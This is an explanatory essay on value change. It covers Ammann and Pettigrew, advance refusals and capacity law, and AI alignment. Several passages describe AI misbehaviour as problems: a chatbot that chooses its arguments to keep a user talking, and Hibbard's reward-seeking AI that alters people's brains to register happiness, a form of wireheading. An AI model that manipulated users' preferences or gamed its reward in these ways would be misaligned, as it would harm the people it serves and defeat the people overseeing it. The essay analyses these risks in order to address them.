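Omar's case is an example of a problem in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. If an AI system can change what people want, it can satisfy their wants by changing them. In *Premise one*, the first in a series of posts on this problem, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. Ammann goes on to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate changes of values, and says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

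For Ammann, whether a change of values is legitimate depends mainly on how far people determined it themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how a government came to power and operates. A legitimate government can still make bad decisions. Similarly, Ammann doesn't ask whether the new values are better than the old ones, because a change of values also changes the standard people would use to answer.

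Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens carefully for several weeks until he hears what his friend hears in it. He is aspiring in Callard's sense, and he could stop at any time. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion of jazz until a recommendation algorithm starts showing Finley videos about it, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

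Ammann counts Daniel's change as legitimate and Elsa's as illegitimate, and places Finley's in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley wasn't looking for anything either, and the algorithm served the company's profits more than Finley's curiosity. Omar's position is similar but probably worse, because Finley's friends can still say that the new love of jazz has gone too far, while Omar is losing touch with the people who might say the same about his change.

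The two criteria can conflict. A novice may freely choose to take vows precisely because they will bind her later, so her choice is self-determined even though she gives up the power to change course. Some good changes may also be dangerous to abandon halfway. Ammann takes such cases seriously and accepts that insisting on legitimacy has drawbacks. Ammann would refuse to press a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful unless everyone affected could back out. Refusing would give up an enormous benefit, but a rule that allowed the button would also help anyone who was sure that their own values deserved to spread.

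Ammann also demands that AI systems not prevent legitimate change. Otherwise, an AI could avoid manipulating people by holding them to the values they started with. George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant considers only what he already likes, he is less likely to discover anything that would change him, as jazz changed Daniel. Ammann relies partly on Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable and should protect their ability to change their minds.

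### Who judges the process?

Elsa's cult could teach its members to love jazz and also to admire the cult's methods. Elsa might then say that the drugs and sleepless nights that made her love the music were the kindest thing anyone ever did for her. Christman's requirement that nothing inhibit her reflection is meant for such cases. Someone applying it has to decide whether her approval comes from clear thinking or from the cult, and Elsa's own opinion can't settle that.

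Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they let people's final values decide. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, hold that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, and propose several constraints on that influence. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened to the person, θ_T is the set of preferences they have at the end, D is how dissatisfied they are when they look back on τ by those preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. Ana's treatment easily meets this constraint, and so does refusing it, because she would be glad either way. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit manipulation, and in Ana's case only those limits could favor one choice over the other.

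Asking people before the change avoids the tendency to protect implanted preferences that comes with asking them afterward, but it tends to protect adapted preferences instead. Suppose a girl has grown up hearing that school is not for girls. When a teacher offers her a place, she refuses, and says she would hate to become the kind of woman who went. Judging the process by her present values will protect the preference that Nussbaum would question.

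We can't avoid choosing between present and later values by finding out what people wanted before anything influenced them. Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, argues that this is impossible even for ordinary legal rights. People often value a right more because the law gave it to them. If the law entitles villagers to a clean river, they may demand far more to give up that right than they would have offered for it if a factory had started with the right to pollute. Some law has to say who starts with the right, so officials can't find out how much the villagers would value the river without any law.

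A weaker requirement is the independence that Mill's judges needed, which rules out approval that the change itself produced. The girl's refusal of school meets this requirement, since the school has not yet taught her anything, and so does Ana's refusal of the treatment. But the girl's refusal may depend on false beliefs about what education does to women, which she could correct by talking to women who went to school. If she still refused, the case for overruling her would have to rest on something like Nussbaum's list, or on her being a child. Ana already has accurate information, so her refusal can't be discounted for false beliefs.

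Another test for influences that work through persuasion is whether they would still work if people knew about them. A biology lecturer can tell Ruth's class that she hopes to make them more sceptical, and still do it. If Omar were told each evening that the chatbot had chosen its arguments to keep him talking, he might well stop finding them convincing. The test has limits, since many advertisements work on people who know they are advertisements, and the clinic's drug would work on Ana however much she knew.

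### Upbringing

Ordinary upbringing does badly on at least two of the tests, since small children don't ask for the values their parents give them and learn many of those values with little reasoning. A standard that condemned every upbringing would be useless, so defenders of these tests have to treat children differently or explain which tests matter most in their case.

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights they can't exercise yet, but which adults can violate in advance by closing off choices that should be theirs when they grow up. This suggests that being able to revise the new values later matters most. Parents may raise a daughter in their religion, but they should also let her learn enough about the world to be able to leave the religion. Once she is an adult, the test of whether she accepts the change after learning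 its history also applies, and it would be a bad sign if her parents had to hide from her how they had raised her.

Keeping a child's future open is not neutral either. A girl who practises the violin for four hours a day gains some choices and loses others, but if she spends her childhood trying everything, she may not learn to do anything well. Religious parents may feel they can't pass on a faith while presenting it as one option among many. Feinberg's standard is therefore much more useful for identifying some bad upbringings, such as one that keeps a child from learning to read, than for choosing between good ones.

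Kanwal and Tran point out that AI systems can't avoid influencing people. This makes the systems' designers partly like parents, who can't avoid shaping a child but are still responsible for how they do it. The company behind Omar's chatbot can't remove all its influence on him, but it can stop training the chatbot to keep him talking and have it mention the two or three good reasons for phoning a friend.

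## Can earlier and later values be weighed against each other?

Nobody can dismiss Ruth's later approval of her education as brainwashing, but she also had her own reasons for wanting to keep her faith. When people have no good grounds for discounting either judgment, they could count both and try to balance them.

Pettigrew compares a person to a company that outlives its managers. Each self is chief executive for a while and should decide on behalf of the whole company, including the selves who have left and those who have yet to arrive. He thinks the chief executive can rely on present beliefs, because reasonable beliefs already take past evidence into account. A later self can't complain about this, since every self wants the best available estimate of the facts. But she could complain if the present self consulted only its own values, so he averages the values of all the selves:

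V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ Uₛ,ᵢ(a, s)

- a is an option, such as accepting the treatment, and V(a) is its overall value. People should choose the option with the highest V(a).
- s is one way things might turn out, including what the person would value at each time.
- P(s | a) is how likely the person now thinks s is if they choose a.
- i stands for one of the person's past, present or future selves.
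- Uₛ,ᵢ(a, s) is the utility, or score, that self i has in s for the outcome of choosing a.
- αₛ,ᵢ is the weight on that self's score. The weights are between 0 and 1, and for each s they add up to 1.
- Σₛ adds up over all the ways things might turn out, and Σᵢ over all the selves.

The description of each outcome has to include everything that any of the selves cares about. Pettigrew shows why with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see the film *Washington*. It could be a biopic, which Maura would score at 3 and Noni at −5, or a political drama, which they would score the other way round. Staying at home is worth 0 to both. Each is 75% sure the film is the kind they like, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. If they average those expectations, going gets 1 and they should go. If they instead average their scores for each kind of film, both kinds get −1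 and they should stay at home. Pettigrew prefers the second method because the friends' agreement about going depends on their disagreeing about both what kind of film it is and which kind is better.

### Ana's threshold

Ana knows what will happen, so her case needs no probabilities. Leaving her past selves aside, let w be the weight on her present self and 1 − w the weight on her later self:

Treatment: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

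Refusal: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

Refusing treatment scores 6 whatever the weights, because Ana then keeps her present values. The 3 she would give an untreated year after treatment isn't counted, because she never acquires those later values if she refuses. Treatment scores higher when w, the weight on her present values, is below 3/7, or about 43%. With equal weights, as in Pettigrew's test for nudges, Ana should refuse.

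Suppose the clinic develops a stronger drug. Ana's scale stops at 10, but utilities need not have a maximum. Ana's present scores for the two lives differ by 4, so treatment comes out better whenever the weight on her later self, multiplied by the rise in that later self's score for a treated year, is more than 4.

| Later score for a treated year | Rise from 2 | Treatment wins if the later self's weight is above |
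|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7 | 57% |
| 12 | 10 | 40% |
| 18 | 16 | 25% |
| 42 | 40 | 10% |

If Ana gives her later self any fixed weight, however small, the method will favour taking a strong enough drug. It therefore favours changes that make people very easily satisfied. An AI system that maximised the sum of someone's ratings over time would have an incentive to make such changes.

The third row uses numbers from Pettigrew's example. Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She would score conservation work at 6 throughout, and she scores police work at 2 now. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that police training makes people value conformity more, and supposes that after training she would score police work at 18. She should join the police if her later self gets more than a quarter of the weight.

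Pettigrew calls a related problem the Stoic objection. Suppose someone living under an oppressive regime scores their life at 2. By campaigning, they could bring about a society that their past, present and later values would all score at 4. If they instead learned to approve of the regime, their later score would be 9, while their past and present scores would stay at 2. With equal weights on one past, one present and one later self, learning to approve averages (2 + 2 + 9) / 3, or about 4.3, which beats the 4 from campaigning. He finds this result intolerable.

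### Choosing the weights

Equal weights have the advantage of staying the same as time passes. Someone who always favours their present self may pay to reverse their own choices, like Arntzenius's customer with the juice and coffee. Pettigrew accepts that such people can lose money but denies that this makes them irrational, because no other set of preferences would serve them better in every choice they might face. He also thinks that requiring equal weights would alienate people from their own decisions, because they would have to give as much weight to a self fifty years away, with whom they may share few memories or values, as to their present self.

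If every self gets equal weight, the answer also depends on how many selves there are. Suppose each year counts as one self, and Ana has composed for 20 years and expects to live another 30. Her composing selves then get 40% of the weight, treatment scores 6.2, and she should accept it. Five years later, with 25 years behind her and 25 ahead, treatment scores 5.5 and she should refuse it, although her values haven't changed.

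Pettigrew prefers weights that depend on how closely the earlier and later selves are connected. He follows Parfit, who argued that shared memories, beliefs and other mental ties often matter more than being the same person. This could justify giving less weight to the distant future, since people usually have less in common with themselves at eighty than with themselves next month. But it doesn't determine Ana's weights, because next year she would keep nearly all her memories but no longer care about music.

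Shared values are another such tie. Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and signs a document giving them to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thought she should refuse, as though the older man were not the person who could release her from the promise. Pettigrew concludes that people may give more weight to selves whose values are closer to their present ones, comparing only the values that bear on the decision.

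This also lets him answer the Stoic objection, because a drug that changes Ana's values more also reduces the weight on her later self. He says the two effects balance out, but that happens only if the weight falls fast enough. If the rise in her score doubles from 7 to 14 while the weight falls from 50% to 40%, treatment goes from being the worse option to the better one.

Weighting by closeness can also favour bad values over good ones. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, starts from Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now but knows that when he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Because his present values get more weight, he should commit the money. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will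 later want to give to charity. By the same reasoning she should choose the portraits, though one could reasonably argue that her later values deserve more weight because they are morally better.

### Only the present

At the extreme, a person could put all the weight on their present values. According to what Parfit called the Present-aim Theory, people have most reason to do whatever best achieves their present aims. On this view w is 1, and Ana should refuse the treatment no matter how content it would make her. The view is attractive because Ana has to decide now, and only what she cares about now can move her to act.

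The philosopher Thomas Nagel rejected this kind of view in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Someone who will be in Italy in six weeks will have a reason to speak Italian then. Nagel thought this gives them a reason to start learning now, whether or not they want to. He argued that people who deny this fail to see the present as just one time among others in their lives. The argument is strong for needs that will arise anyway. Like Davies's case for pensions, it gives less support to the treatment, since Ana will have the later values only if she accepts it.

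Parfit challenged the simplest version of the Present-aim Theory by imagining a man who cares about his pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, knowing exactly how much it will hurt. The simplest version accepts whatever aims people have, so it can't criticise him. Parfit favoured a version that counts some aims as irrational. Ana's love of music is nothing like indifference to Tuesdays, so she could refuse on that version too.

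Treating all times alike has its own difficulty, because past values then count too. As a young man, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He asked whether it gave him any reason to write poems once he had lost it. Brandt thought it would be strange for people to decide partly based on what they wanted ten years ago.

Pettigrew thinks people's past wishes can sometimes count. In his example, Roshni's grandmother gave up much of her painting and her country walks to educate Roshni, and hoped that she would go to university. Now that her grandmother is dead and Roshni is nearly undecided about going, it seems reasonable for her to give that hope some weight. People's past selves make sacrifices too, and he argues that anyone who has fairly benefited from those sacrifices ought to give their past selves' wishes some weight.

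He doesn't count an action as a sacrifice if its purpose was to get something in return. Oddly, this makes Ana's claim weaker the more firmly she was set on a life in music. If she practised for hours at fifteen to become a composer, she was making an investment, and his rule gives her present self no duty to respect it. If she practised only to keep her options open, she was making a sacrifice, and her wishes at fifteen should count.

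Pettigrew also relies on the idea that Roshni can benefit her grandmother by fulfilling her wishes. Choo's view implies that she can't, because people don't benefit when a desire about the future comes true after they have stopped having it. Choo thinks people can benefit from fulfilled desires about the past, however. Helen, at fifty, wants to have sung well at karaoke as a student, and on Choo's view she is better off now if she did. If Choo is right, Ana can't benefit the girl she was at fifteen by composing, and any weight given to the girl's wishes has to come from gratitude or a sense of debt.

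### Choices that look wrong either way

In Bykvist's 2006 paper, a person considering marriage will wish they had chosen differently whatever they do. Suppose that if they married, they would score marriage at 5 and single life at 7, and if they stayed single, they would score single life at 3 and marriage at 6. Bykvist counts only how people feel about the life they lead, so the person should marry, because they would score married life at 5 if married and single life at only 3 if single.

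Pettigrew also leaves out the scores a person would later give to lives they don't lead, but he counts their present scores for both options. His example is Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she scores writing it at 7 now and 4 afterward, and not writing it at 5 throughout, she should write it as long as her present scores get more than a third of the weight.

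Pettigrew argues that a choice isn't necessarily a mistake just because the person can foresee preferring the alternative. Suppose diners must choose between two set menus. On the first, they take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream slightly more, and then they eat lemon sorbet. On the second, they take a pill that makes them hate both, chocolate slightly less, and then they eat chocolate ice cream. Everyone who chooses the first menu will wish they had the other dessert, and no one who chooses the second will, yet the first menu is obviously better.

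He is surely right about desserts, where little matters except enjoyment. But the first pill works much like Heathwood's complacency pill, and the comparison with desserts is less convincing when people already care about something the pill would make them give up.

### Do the two scores share a scale?

All this arithmetic assumes that a point is worth the same to Ana before and after treatment, which may not hold. Economists and philosophers have long found it hard to compare how strongly two people want things, and in 2015 the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued that the same problem arises within one life when an experience transforms someone's preferences.

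Pettigrew measures the strength of a desire by the risks a person would take to satisfy it. Suppose Ana's worst possible year scores 0 and her best 10. If she thinks a treated year is as good as a 20% chance of the best year and an 80% chance of the worst, she scores it at 2. But the choice of 0 and 10 was arbitrary, like choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit, and the treated Ana's 9 comes from a separate measurement. If the two scales have the same zero but one of her later points is worth only half a present point, the 9 becomes 4.5, and Ana should refuse treatment at any weight. If a later point is worth two present points, the 9 becomes 18, and she should accept treatment whenever w is below three quarters.

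A simple remedy is to declare that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad for them and everyone's best is equally good. Pettigrew objects that someone could then raise his score for a lemon ice cream just by imagining ever more horrible tortures, because each would become the new worst outcome on his scale. The economist John Harsanyi proposed instead that one person imagine being each of the others and rank the results. To do this, Ana would have to imagine caring about what her treated self cares about, and Paul thinks that people can't do so in the cases that matter most.

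The treatment may leave some preferences unchanged. If Ana prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same margin before and after, that margin gives the two scales a common unit, though they still lack a common zero. Adding 3 points to every score on her later scale would not change any of her later preferences, but if the two scales are weighted equally, it would raise the score for treatment from 5.5 to 7 while the score for refusal stayed at 6.

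Pettigrew compares changes in a person's values over time with the gaps that the person saw between options at one time. Suppose Ana now scores a year with a successful premiere at 9, an ordinary untreated year at 6, a year with a broken wrist at 3 and a treated year at 2. Once treated, she might judge that a treated year has risen in her opinion by as much as the gap she used to see between it and a premiere year, which is 7 points. She might also judge that an ordinary untreated year has fallen by the gap she used to see between it and a year with a broken wrist, which is 3 points. These two judgements fix the unit and zero of her later scale relative to her old one, so her later scores on the old scale are 9 for a treated year and 3 for an ordinary untreated year.

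He thinks it reasonable to expect people to make these comparisons. But after treatment, Ana would have to remember how much a premiere once mattered to her, and the patients with spinal cord injuries recalled an improvement that their earlier ratings didn't show. Ana also has to decide before she can compare. She could ask former composers, but she would need to know that their old scales matched hers.

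### Who sets the weights?

Burri thinks the method gives limited practical help even with a common scale. The only rational requirement is that the weights add up to 1, which doesn't settle what Fernando should do. He can reach a decision another way and then check that it fits some set of weights. Pettigrew's remarks on closeness and sacrifice are meant to help people choose sensible weights, but many other considerations could matter, including how good the values are. Burri still recommends the book and doubts that decision theory can do much better.

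In a 2021 review, David Strohmaier suggests that Pettigrew's book is too brief about higher-order utilities, which measure how much people want to have particular values. Their chapter is only three pages long, although they come up again later. Pettigrew rejects letting them decide the matter, because people's wishes about their own values would then overrule everything else they value. They could still affect how much weight earlier and later values get. For example, Giang would welcome becoming less serious, which gives him a reason to give weight to his later self's values. Ana lacks that reason because she doesn't want to become someone who finds music boring.

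Pettigrew leaves the choice of weights to the present self, and Ana's choice may depend on when she makes it. If she gives 60% of the weight to her present values, treatment scores 4.8 and she should refuse. If she is treated and later reassesses the decision, giving 60% of the weight to her new values, treatment scores 6.2 and she will conclude that she was right to accept.

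## What do law and medicine do when earlier and later wishes conflict?

Doctors and judges often have to act before anyone has settled how much a person's earlier and later values should count. Philosophers usually discuss this question using the case of a woman who wrote, while she was well, that she wanted no life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. She develops dementia, forgets the document, and enjoys her days. Then she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

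The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote about paternalism) discussed such a patient in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student, Andrew Firlik, had described Margo, an Alzheimer's patient he often visited. She read mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped around from day to day, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo had once signed a document refusing treatment.

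### Margo then and Margo now

Ronald Dworkin distinguished between two kinds of interests. People have experiential interests in things they enjoy while doing them, such as eating a good sandwich, and critical interests in whatever they think makes their lives worthwhile, such as being close to their children or doing serious work. Margo can still enjoy things, but she can no longer think about her life as a whole. Dworkin held that her critical interests survive this loss, because what happens to her now is still part of her life. In his view, if she had hated the idea of spending her last years confused, prolonging those years makes her life worse, even if each day is pleasant.

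He made a similar argument about autonomy. We let people make their own decisions, including foolish ones, so that they can shape their lives by their own convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so he thought her present wishes lacked the authority of her earlier refusal. He accepted that there might be other good reasons to treat her, but thought that doctors who did so would violate her autonomy.

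Rebecca Dresser, who works on law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should attend to Margo as she is now. She argued that people who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and may imagine something much worse than Margo's life. She also doubted that most people care about the overall shape of their lives as much as Dworkin supposed. She thought the state could reasonably protect patients who still benefit from living, whatever they once signed.

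Dresser added that dementia may change someone so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the refusal. But the signer, like Ana, could still dread future pain as her own. Dresser's point about ignorance is better, and it fits the evidence that healthy people underrate life with a colostomy. It wouldn't apply, though, to a nurse who had spent thirty years with patients like Margo and signed the refusal anyway.

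Agnieszka Jaworska took a middle view in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, not just want them. Someone who values an activity thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and judges themselves partly by how they live up to that value. A person can do this without grasping their life as a whole. Her examples include Dr B, an Alzheimer's patient who was proud of helping with a psychologist's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler". Jaworska thinks carers should treat such values as authoritative, and supply the planning and memory that the patient lacks.

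On her view, a patient who still values being there for her husband should get the antibiotics. If Margo has only passing wants, her earlier refusal could still apply. The test is hard to apply because carers would have to tell a value from a strong wish in someone who may be unable to explain either.

### Euthanasia on an earlier request

Dutch law lets people request euthanasia in writing in advance, for a time when they can no longer express their will. In April 2016, a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia who had made such requests in 2012 and 2015. Pans (2022) describes both requests as unclearly worded. The 2012 request was for euthanasia at a time when she was still somewhat competent and could no longer live at home with her husband. Shortly before her death, she moved to a nursing home, where she was angry and frightened, cried a lot and wandered at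 night. Her wish to die came and went, and she could no longer express it well. The doctor did not discuss it with her, and secretly put a sedative in her coffee. The woman rose up during the injection, either to resist or because it startled her.

Prosecutors charged the doctor, but a district court found that she had acted with due care, and the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) found no error in that decision. It held that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient whose advanced dementia prevents them from expressing their will, under these conditions:

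- The request must specifically cover that situation. Doctors may interpret it by looking at other evidence of what the patient intended, as well as its wording.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Advanced dementia can cause such suffering even without another illness.
- The patient must not be behaving or speaking in a way that shows their condition isn't the one they described.
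- The doctor must meet the other legal requirements for euthanasia, and has reason to consult two independent doctors instead of one.

The court also accepted that a doctor might sedate a patient beforehand in case they behaved irrationally or unpredictably. Later that year, the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie, the committees that review every Dutch euthanasia case, revised their guidance in *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*. NRC's *Wilsverklaring krijgt meer gewicht bij euthanasie* (2020) reported that a written request now stays valid even if the patient has deep dementia and no longer knows what they are saying. No later ruling or statute appears to have reversed this by 2026.

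The earlier wish governs here, but only for patients who are suffering, so Margo could not have euthanasia however clearly she had asked for it. The court treats what patients say and do now as evidence of whether the situation they described has arrived, not as a new decision. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, and a doctor who sedates a patient before euthanasia removes her last chance to show that she objects.

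### Refusals that later conduct can defeat

In England and Wales, adults can refuse treatment in advance but cannot demand it. Ruck Keene (2026) explains in *Advance Decisions* that a valid and applicable refusal has the same effect as one made at the time by a patient with capacity. Poole (2025), a judge in the Court of Protection, held that such a refusal must be followed regardless of the patient's best interests. One hospital trust paid £45,000 to the family of Brenda Grant after staff gave her artificial nutrition for 22 months despite her advance refusal.

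In English law, a patient doesn't have to be suffering for an advance refusal of treatment to bind doctors, so if Margo's refusal clearly covered antibiotics, they might have to let her die of pneumonia. But section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* makes an advance refusal invalid if the person has done anything "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal remaining their fixed decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* give the example of a former Jehovah's Witness, whose old faith forbids blood transfusions. If she has forgotten to destroy her written refusal of blood, hardly anyone would hold her to it.

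Cases are harder to decide when the inconsistency appears only after someone has lost capacity. In September 2021, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with Alzheimer's disease was in hospital with severe anaemia after bleeding from a stomach tumour. With a transfusion and further treatment, she might live another five to ten years. In 2001 she had stated in writing that she refused blood under all circumstances. In hospital, she told a geriatrician that she would accept a transfusion to save her life if the blood was free of disease. Half an hour later she refused, even if it meant dying, and said she had made her peace with Jehovah.

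After a late-night telephone hearing in *Re PW*, Poole (2021) ruled that the woman lacked capacity, that her earlier refusal was no longer valid, and that a transfusion was in her best interests. He held that words as well as actions can invalidate an earlier refusal, even after the person has lost capacity. He gave more weight to her first answer because the geriatrician believed she was thinking when she gave it and reciting when she later refused. But believers often recite when they talk about their faith, so a formulaic answer may still be sincere.

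Poole also relied on what the woman had done before the hospital interviews. In 2020, while she presumably still had capacity, she had given her children authority over most of her medical care. The children were hostile to her religion, yet she told them nothing about refusing blood. The case is therefore a less clear example of later wishes prevailing over earlier ones than it first appears.

Ruck Keene describes a narrower reading of the Act, under which only conduct before the loss of capacity counts. That reading would give doctors a clear rule, but could oblige them to withhold treatment from someone begging for it. In an earlier case, *Re QQ* (2016), another judge remarked in passing that a patient's fleeting willingness to accept treatment would not invalidate an otherwise valid refusal. Christie called for clearer law in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*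 (2019), but Parliament had not changed the provision by January 2026. The Act's main code of practice still dates from 2007, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*.

A more recent case had the same outcome as *Re PW*. Kitzinger (2025) observed hearings about a 90-year-old woman with dementia who had signed a refusal of all hospital treatment in 2023. She had been miserable in her nursing home, but by November 2025 she was eating more and had sung along to "Oh, Pretty Woman". The judge ruled her refusal invalid because she had so often acted against it. Her lawyer pointed out that she had accepted hospital admission and left such decisions to her daughter and the nurses. There was also evidence that she had never meant what she signed. She had refused to let the nurse who wrote the document read it back to her, and the supposed witness had not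 been in the room.

Kitzinger has made an advance refusal too, and wants the decisions she makes with capacity to overrule anything she may want when she lacks it. One of her readers described a mother whose dementia had made her uncharacteristically compliant. The mother agreed to go into hospital, then refused as soon as the reader reminded her what she had written. If dementia makes people agreeable, their agreement is poor evidence that they have changed their minds.

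An advance refusal also fails if circumstances arise that the person did not anticipate and that would have affected the decision. This rule could be read to cover every patient whose feelings have changed, because they might not have signed if they had known how they would feel. Ruck Keene thinks this reading comes close to replacing autonomy with paternalism. It would also invalidate the refusals of people who foresaw the change and signed in order to overrule their later feelings.

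### Agreements that bind a later self

Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. Some psychiatric patients want a similar arrangement. A woman with bipolar disorder might write, while well, that her manic episodes begin with sleepless nights and reckless spending, and ask doctors to admit her when these signs appear, even if she objects. This arrangement assumes that the wishes she expresses while well are authoritative and that her later objection is a symptom of her illness.

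Many people with the disorder accept this assumption. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) analysed comments from 565 people who reported having it. 82% favoured such agreements, and most of those said that illness distorted their thinking. This is better support for compulsory treatment than the later approval that some involuntary patients give, because people agree before they are treated against their will, often with past episodes to judge by.

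The agreement would help the woman most at the start of an episode, before she has emptied her bank account. But she may still understand her situation then and be able to make decisions. If so, doctors who admit her will be overriding a refusal she has the capacity to make, so they can't justify it by saying that only her well self has capacity. If they wait until she has lost capacity, the money may be gone.

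Dutch law provides for self-binding agreements, but English law gives them much less force. In England, an advance request for treatment counts only as evidence of past wishes, and people cannot validly tell doctors to ignore later conduct that contradicts their advance refusal. In a 2003 judgment, Mr Justice Munby compared an irrevocable refusal of life-saving treatment to selling oneself into slavery.

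English mental health law also lets doctors override some earlier refusals. If the law allows them to give a psychiatric treatment without consent, they can usually do so despite an advance refusal, though they should give the refusal considerable weight. They must follow an advance refusal of electroconvulsive therapy, except in some emergencies.

The Mental Health Act 2025 will give earlier wishes more weight. Health bodies will have to tell people at risk of detention that they can record their wishes in an "advance choice document", and help those who want to make one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) says this duty falls short of the statutory right a parliamentary committee had recommended. Doctors will also need a second opinion and a compelling reason before giving certain treatments that conflict with a valid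 advance refusal. Neither provision was in force when the Act received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025.

### A patient with two states

Deep brain stimulation can relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by delivering electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain. *Manipuleerbare wilsbekwaamheid* ("manipulable capacity"; Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old man whom the stimulation had made manic. He became grandiose and chaotic and ran up serious debts, and mood-stabilising drugs did not control the mania. Without stimulation he was no longer manic, but he was too disabled to leave his bed. He could live in a nursing home with the stimulator off, or in a psychiatric hospital with it on.

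His doctors asked him to decide while the stimulator was off, because they judged that he had capacity then and lacked it when manic. He chose to have it on and entered a psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

His doctors could move him from one state to the other and back, so they did not have to choose between an earlier and a later self. They also avoided the problem with Ana's testimonials, because he approved of the stimulation while it was not affecting his judgement. Although a man who can't get out of bed might accept almost anything to move again, his disability was a real part of the life he would have had without stimulation, so he had good reason to take it into account.

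### Capacity as a tie-breaker

The doctors in the Parkinson's case followed the wish the patient expressed while having capacity, and self-binding agreements are mostly meant to do the same. Dutch euthanasia law follows the earlier wish, but only when the patient is suffering unbearably. After a patient loses capacity, English law also starts from the earlier wish, but still lets the patient's present wish override it.

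Under the Mental Capacity Act, people have capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate their decision. An unwise decision doesn't show that they lack capacity. Assessors can therefore, at least in principle, judge capacity without deciding whose values are better, which makes it an attractive tie-breaker between earlier and later wishes.

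But Ana has capacity both before and after treatment. She can explain her refusal now as well as she could explain being glad afterward. The law therefore forbids her husband to drug her now, and if he did it anyway, it would forbid anyone to reverse the treatment against her later wishes. In both cases, the law protects the wishes she has at the time, without settling whether the treatment is good for her.

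A self-binding agreement wouldn't help her either. Suppose she took the treatment in ten doses and made the clinic promise to stop after the fifth, even if she wanted to go on. She would still have capacity after the fifth dose, and Poole observes that advance decisions don't bind people who have capacity, so she could release the clinic from its promise.

The treated Ana does not seem to lack capacity just because she can no longer weigh the value of music. If losing an old value were enough to remove capacity, Ruth's parents could say that Ruth was no longer fit to make decisions about religion. Courts have sometimes gone some way towards treating an inability to weigh something as a lack of capacity. In 2012 a judge found that a highly intelligent woman with severe anorexia could not decide about forcible feeding, because her fear of gaining weight prevented her from weighing the matter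 properly. The treated Ana, however, would not be gripped by fear. She would be calm and would simply care about other things.

Suppose the man with Parkinson's disease had had capacity both with the stimulator on and with it off, and had wanted it left as it was each time. His doctors could then have obtained either answer, on or off, by choosing when to ask him.

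## How does an AI judge the future by people's present values?

An AI system would have the same power as those doctors over anyone whose values it could change. If its designers reward it for making people happy, it can earn the reward by improving people's lives or by altering the people themselves until almost anything makes them look happy.

Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, later found this flaw in a proposal of his own. In 2001 he had suggested that AI systems learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and use that happiness to reinforce their own behaviour. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, concedes that such a system might alter people to make them express more happiness. One of his drawings shows an AI that earns a reward by working for a man and then operates on the man's brain, so that it earns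 the reward whether or not it helps him. Hibbard classes this as a form of wireheading, although the AI gets its reward through someone else's brain. In the original wireheading experiment, in 1954, rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains.

He proposed a fix in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) and developed it in the book. The AI would still try to bring about a future that people think is good, but people alive now would judge that future by their current values.

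### From a person to a score

Hibbard would have the AI learn people's values by observing them, much as translation software improved once it learned from large samples of real language instead of linguists' rules. He doesn't ask people to write their values down, because they do it badly. He cites experiments in which men said which of two photographed women they preferred, and researchers secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Many happily explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down.

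But an AI has to be powerful to learn human values accurately, and a powerful AI isn't safe until it has learned them. Hibbard therefore divides the work between two agents:

1. A first agent watches people for as long as the designers choose, and builds a model of the world that includes a model of each person. It doesn't act. Separate AI systems, each of which talks to only one person, do the interacting that it learns from.
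2. A second agent, which can act, takes over this model and uses it to predict where each possible action would lead.
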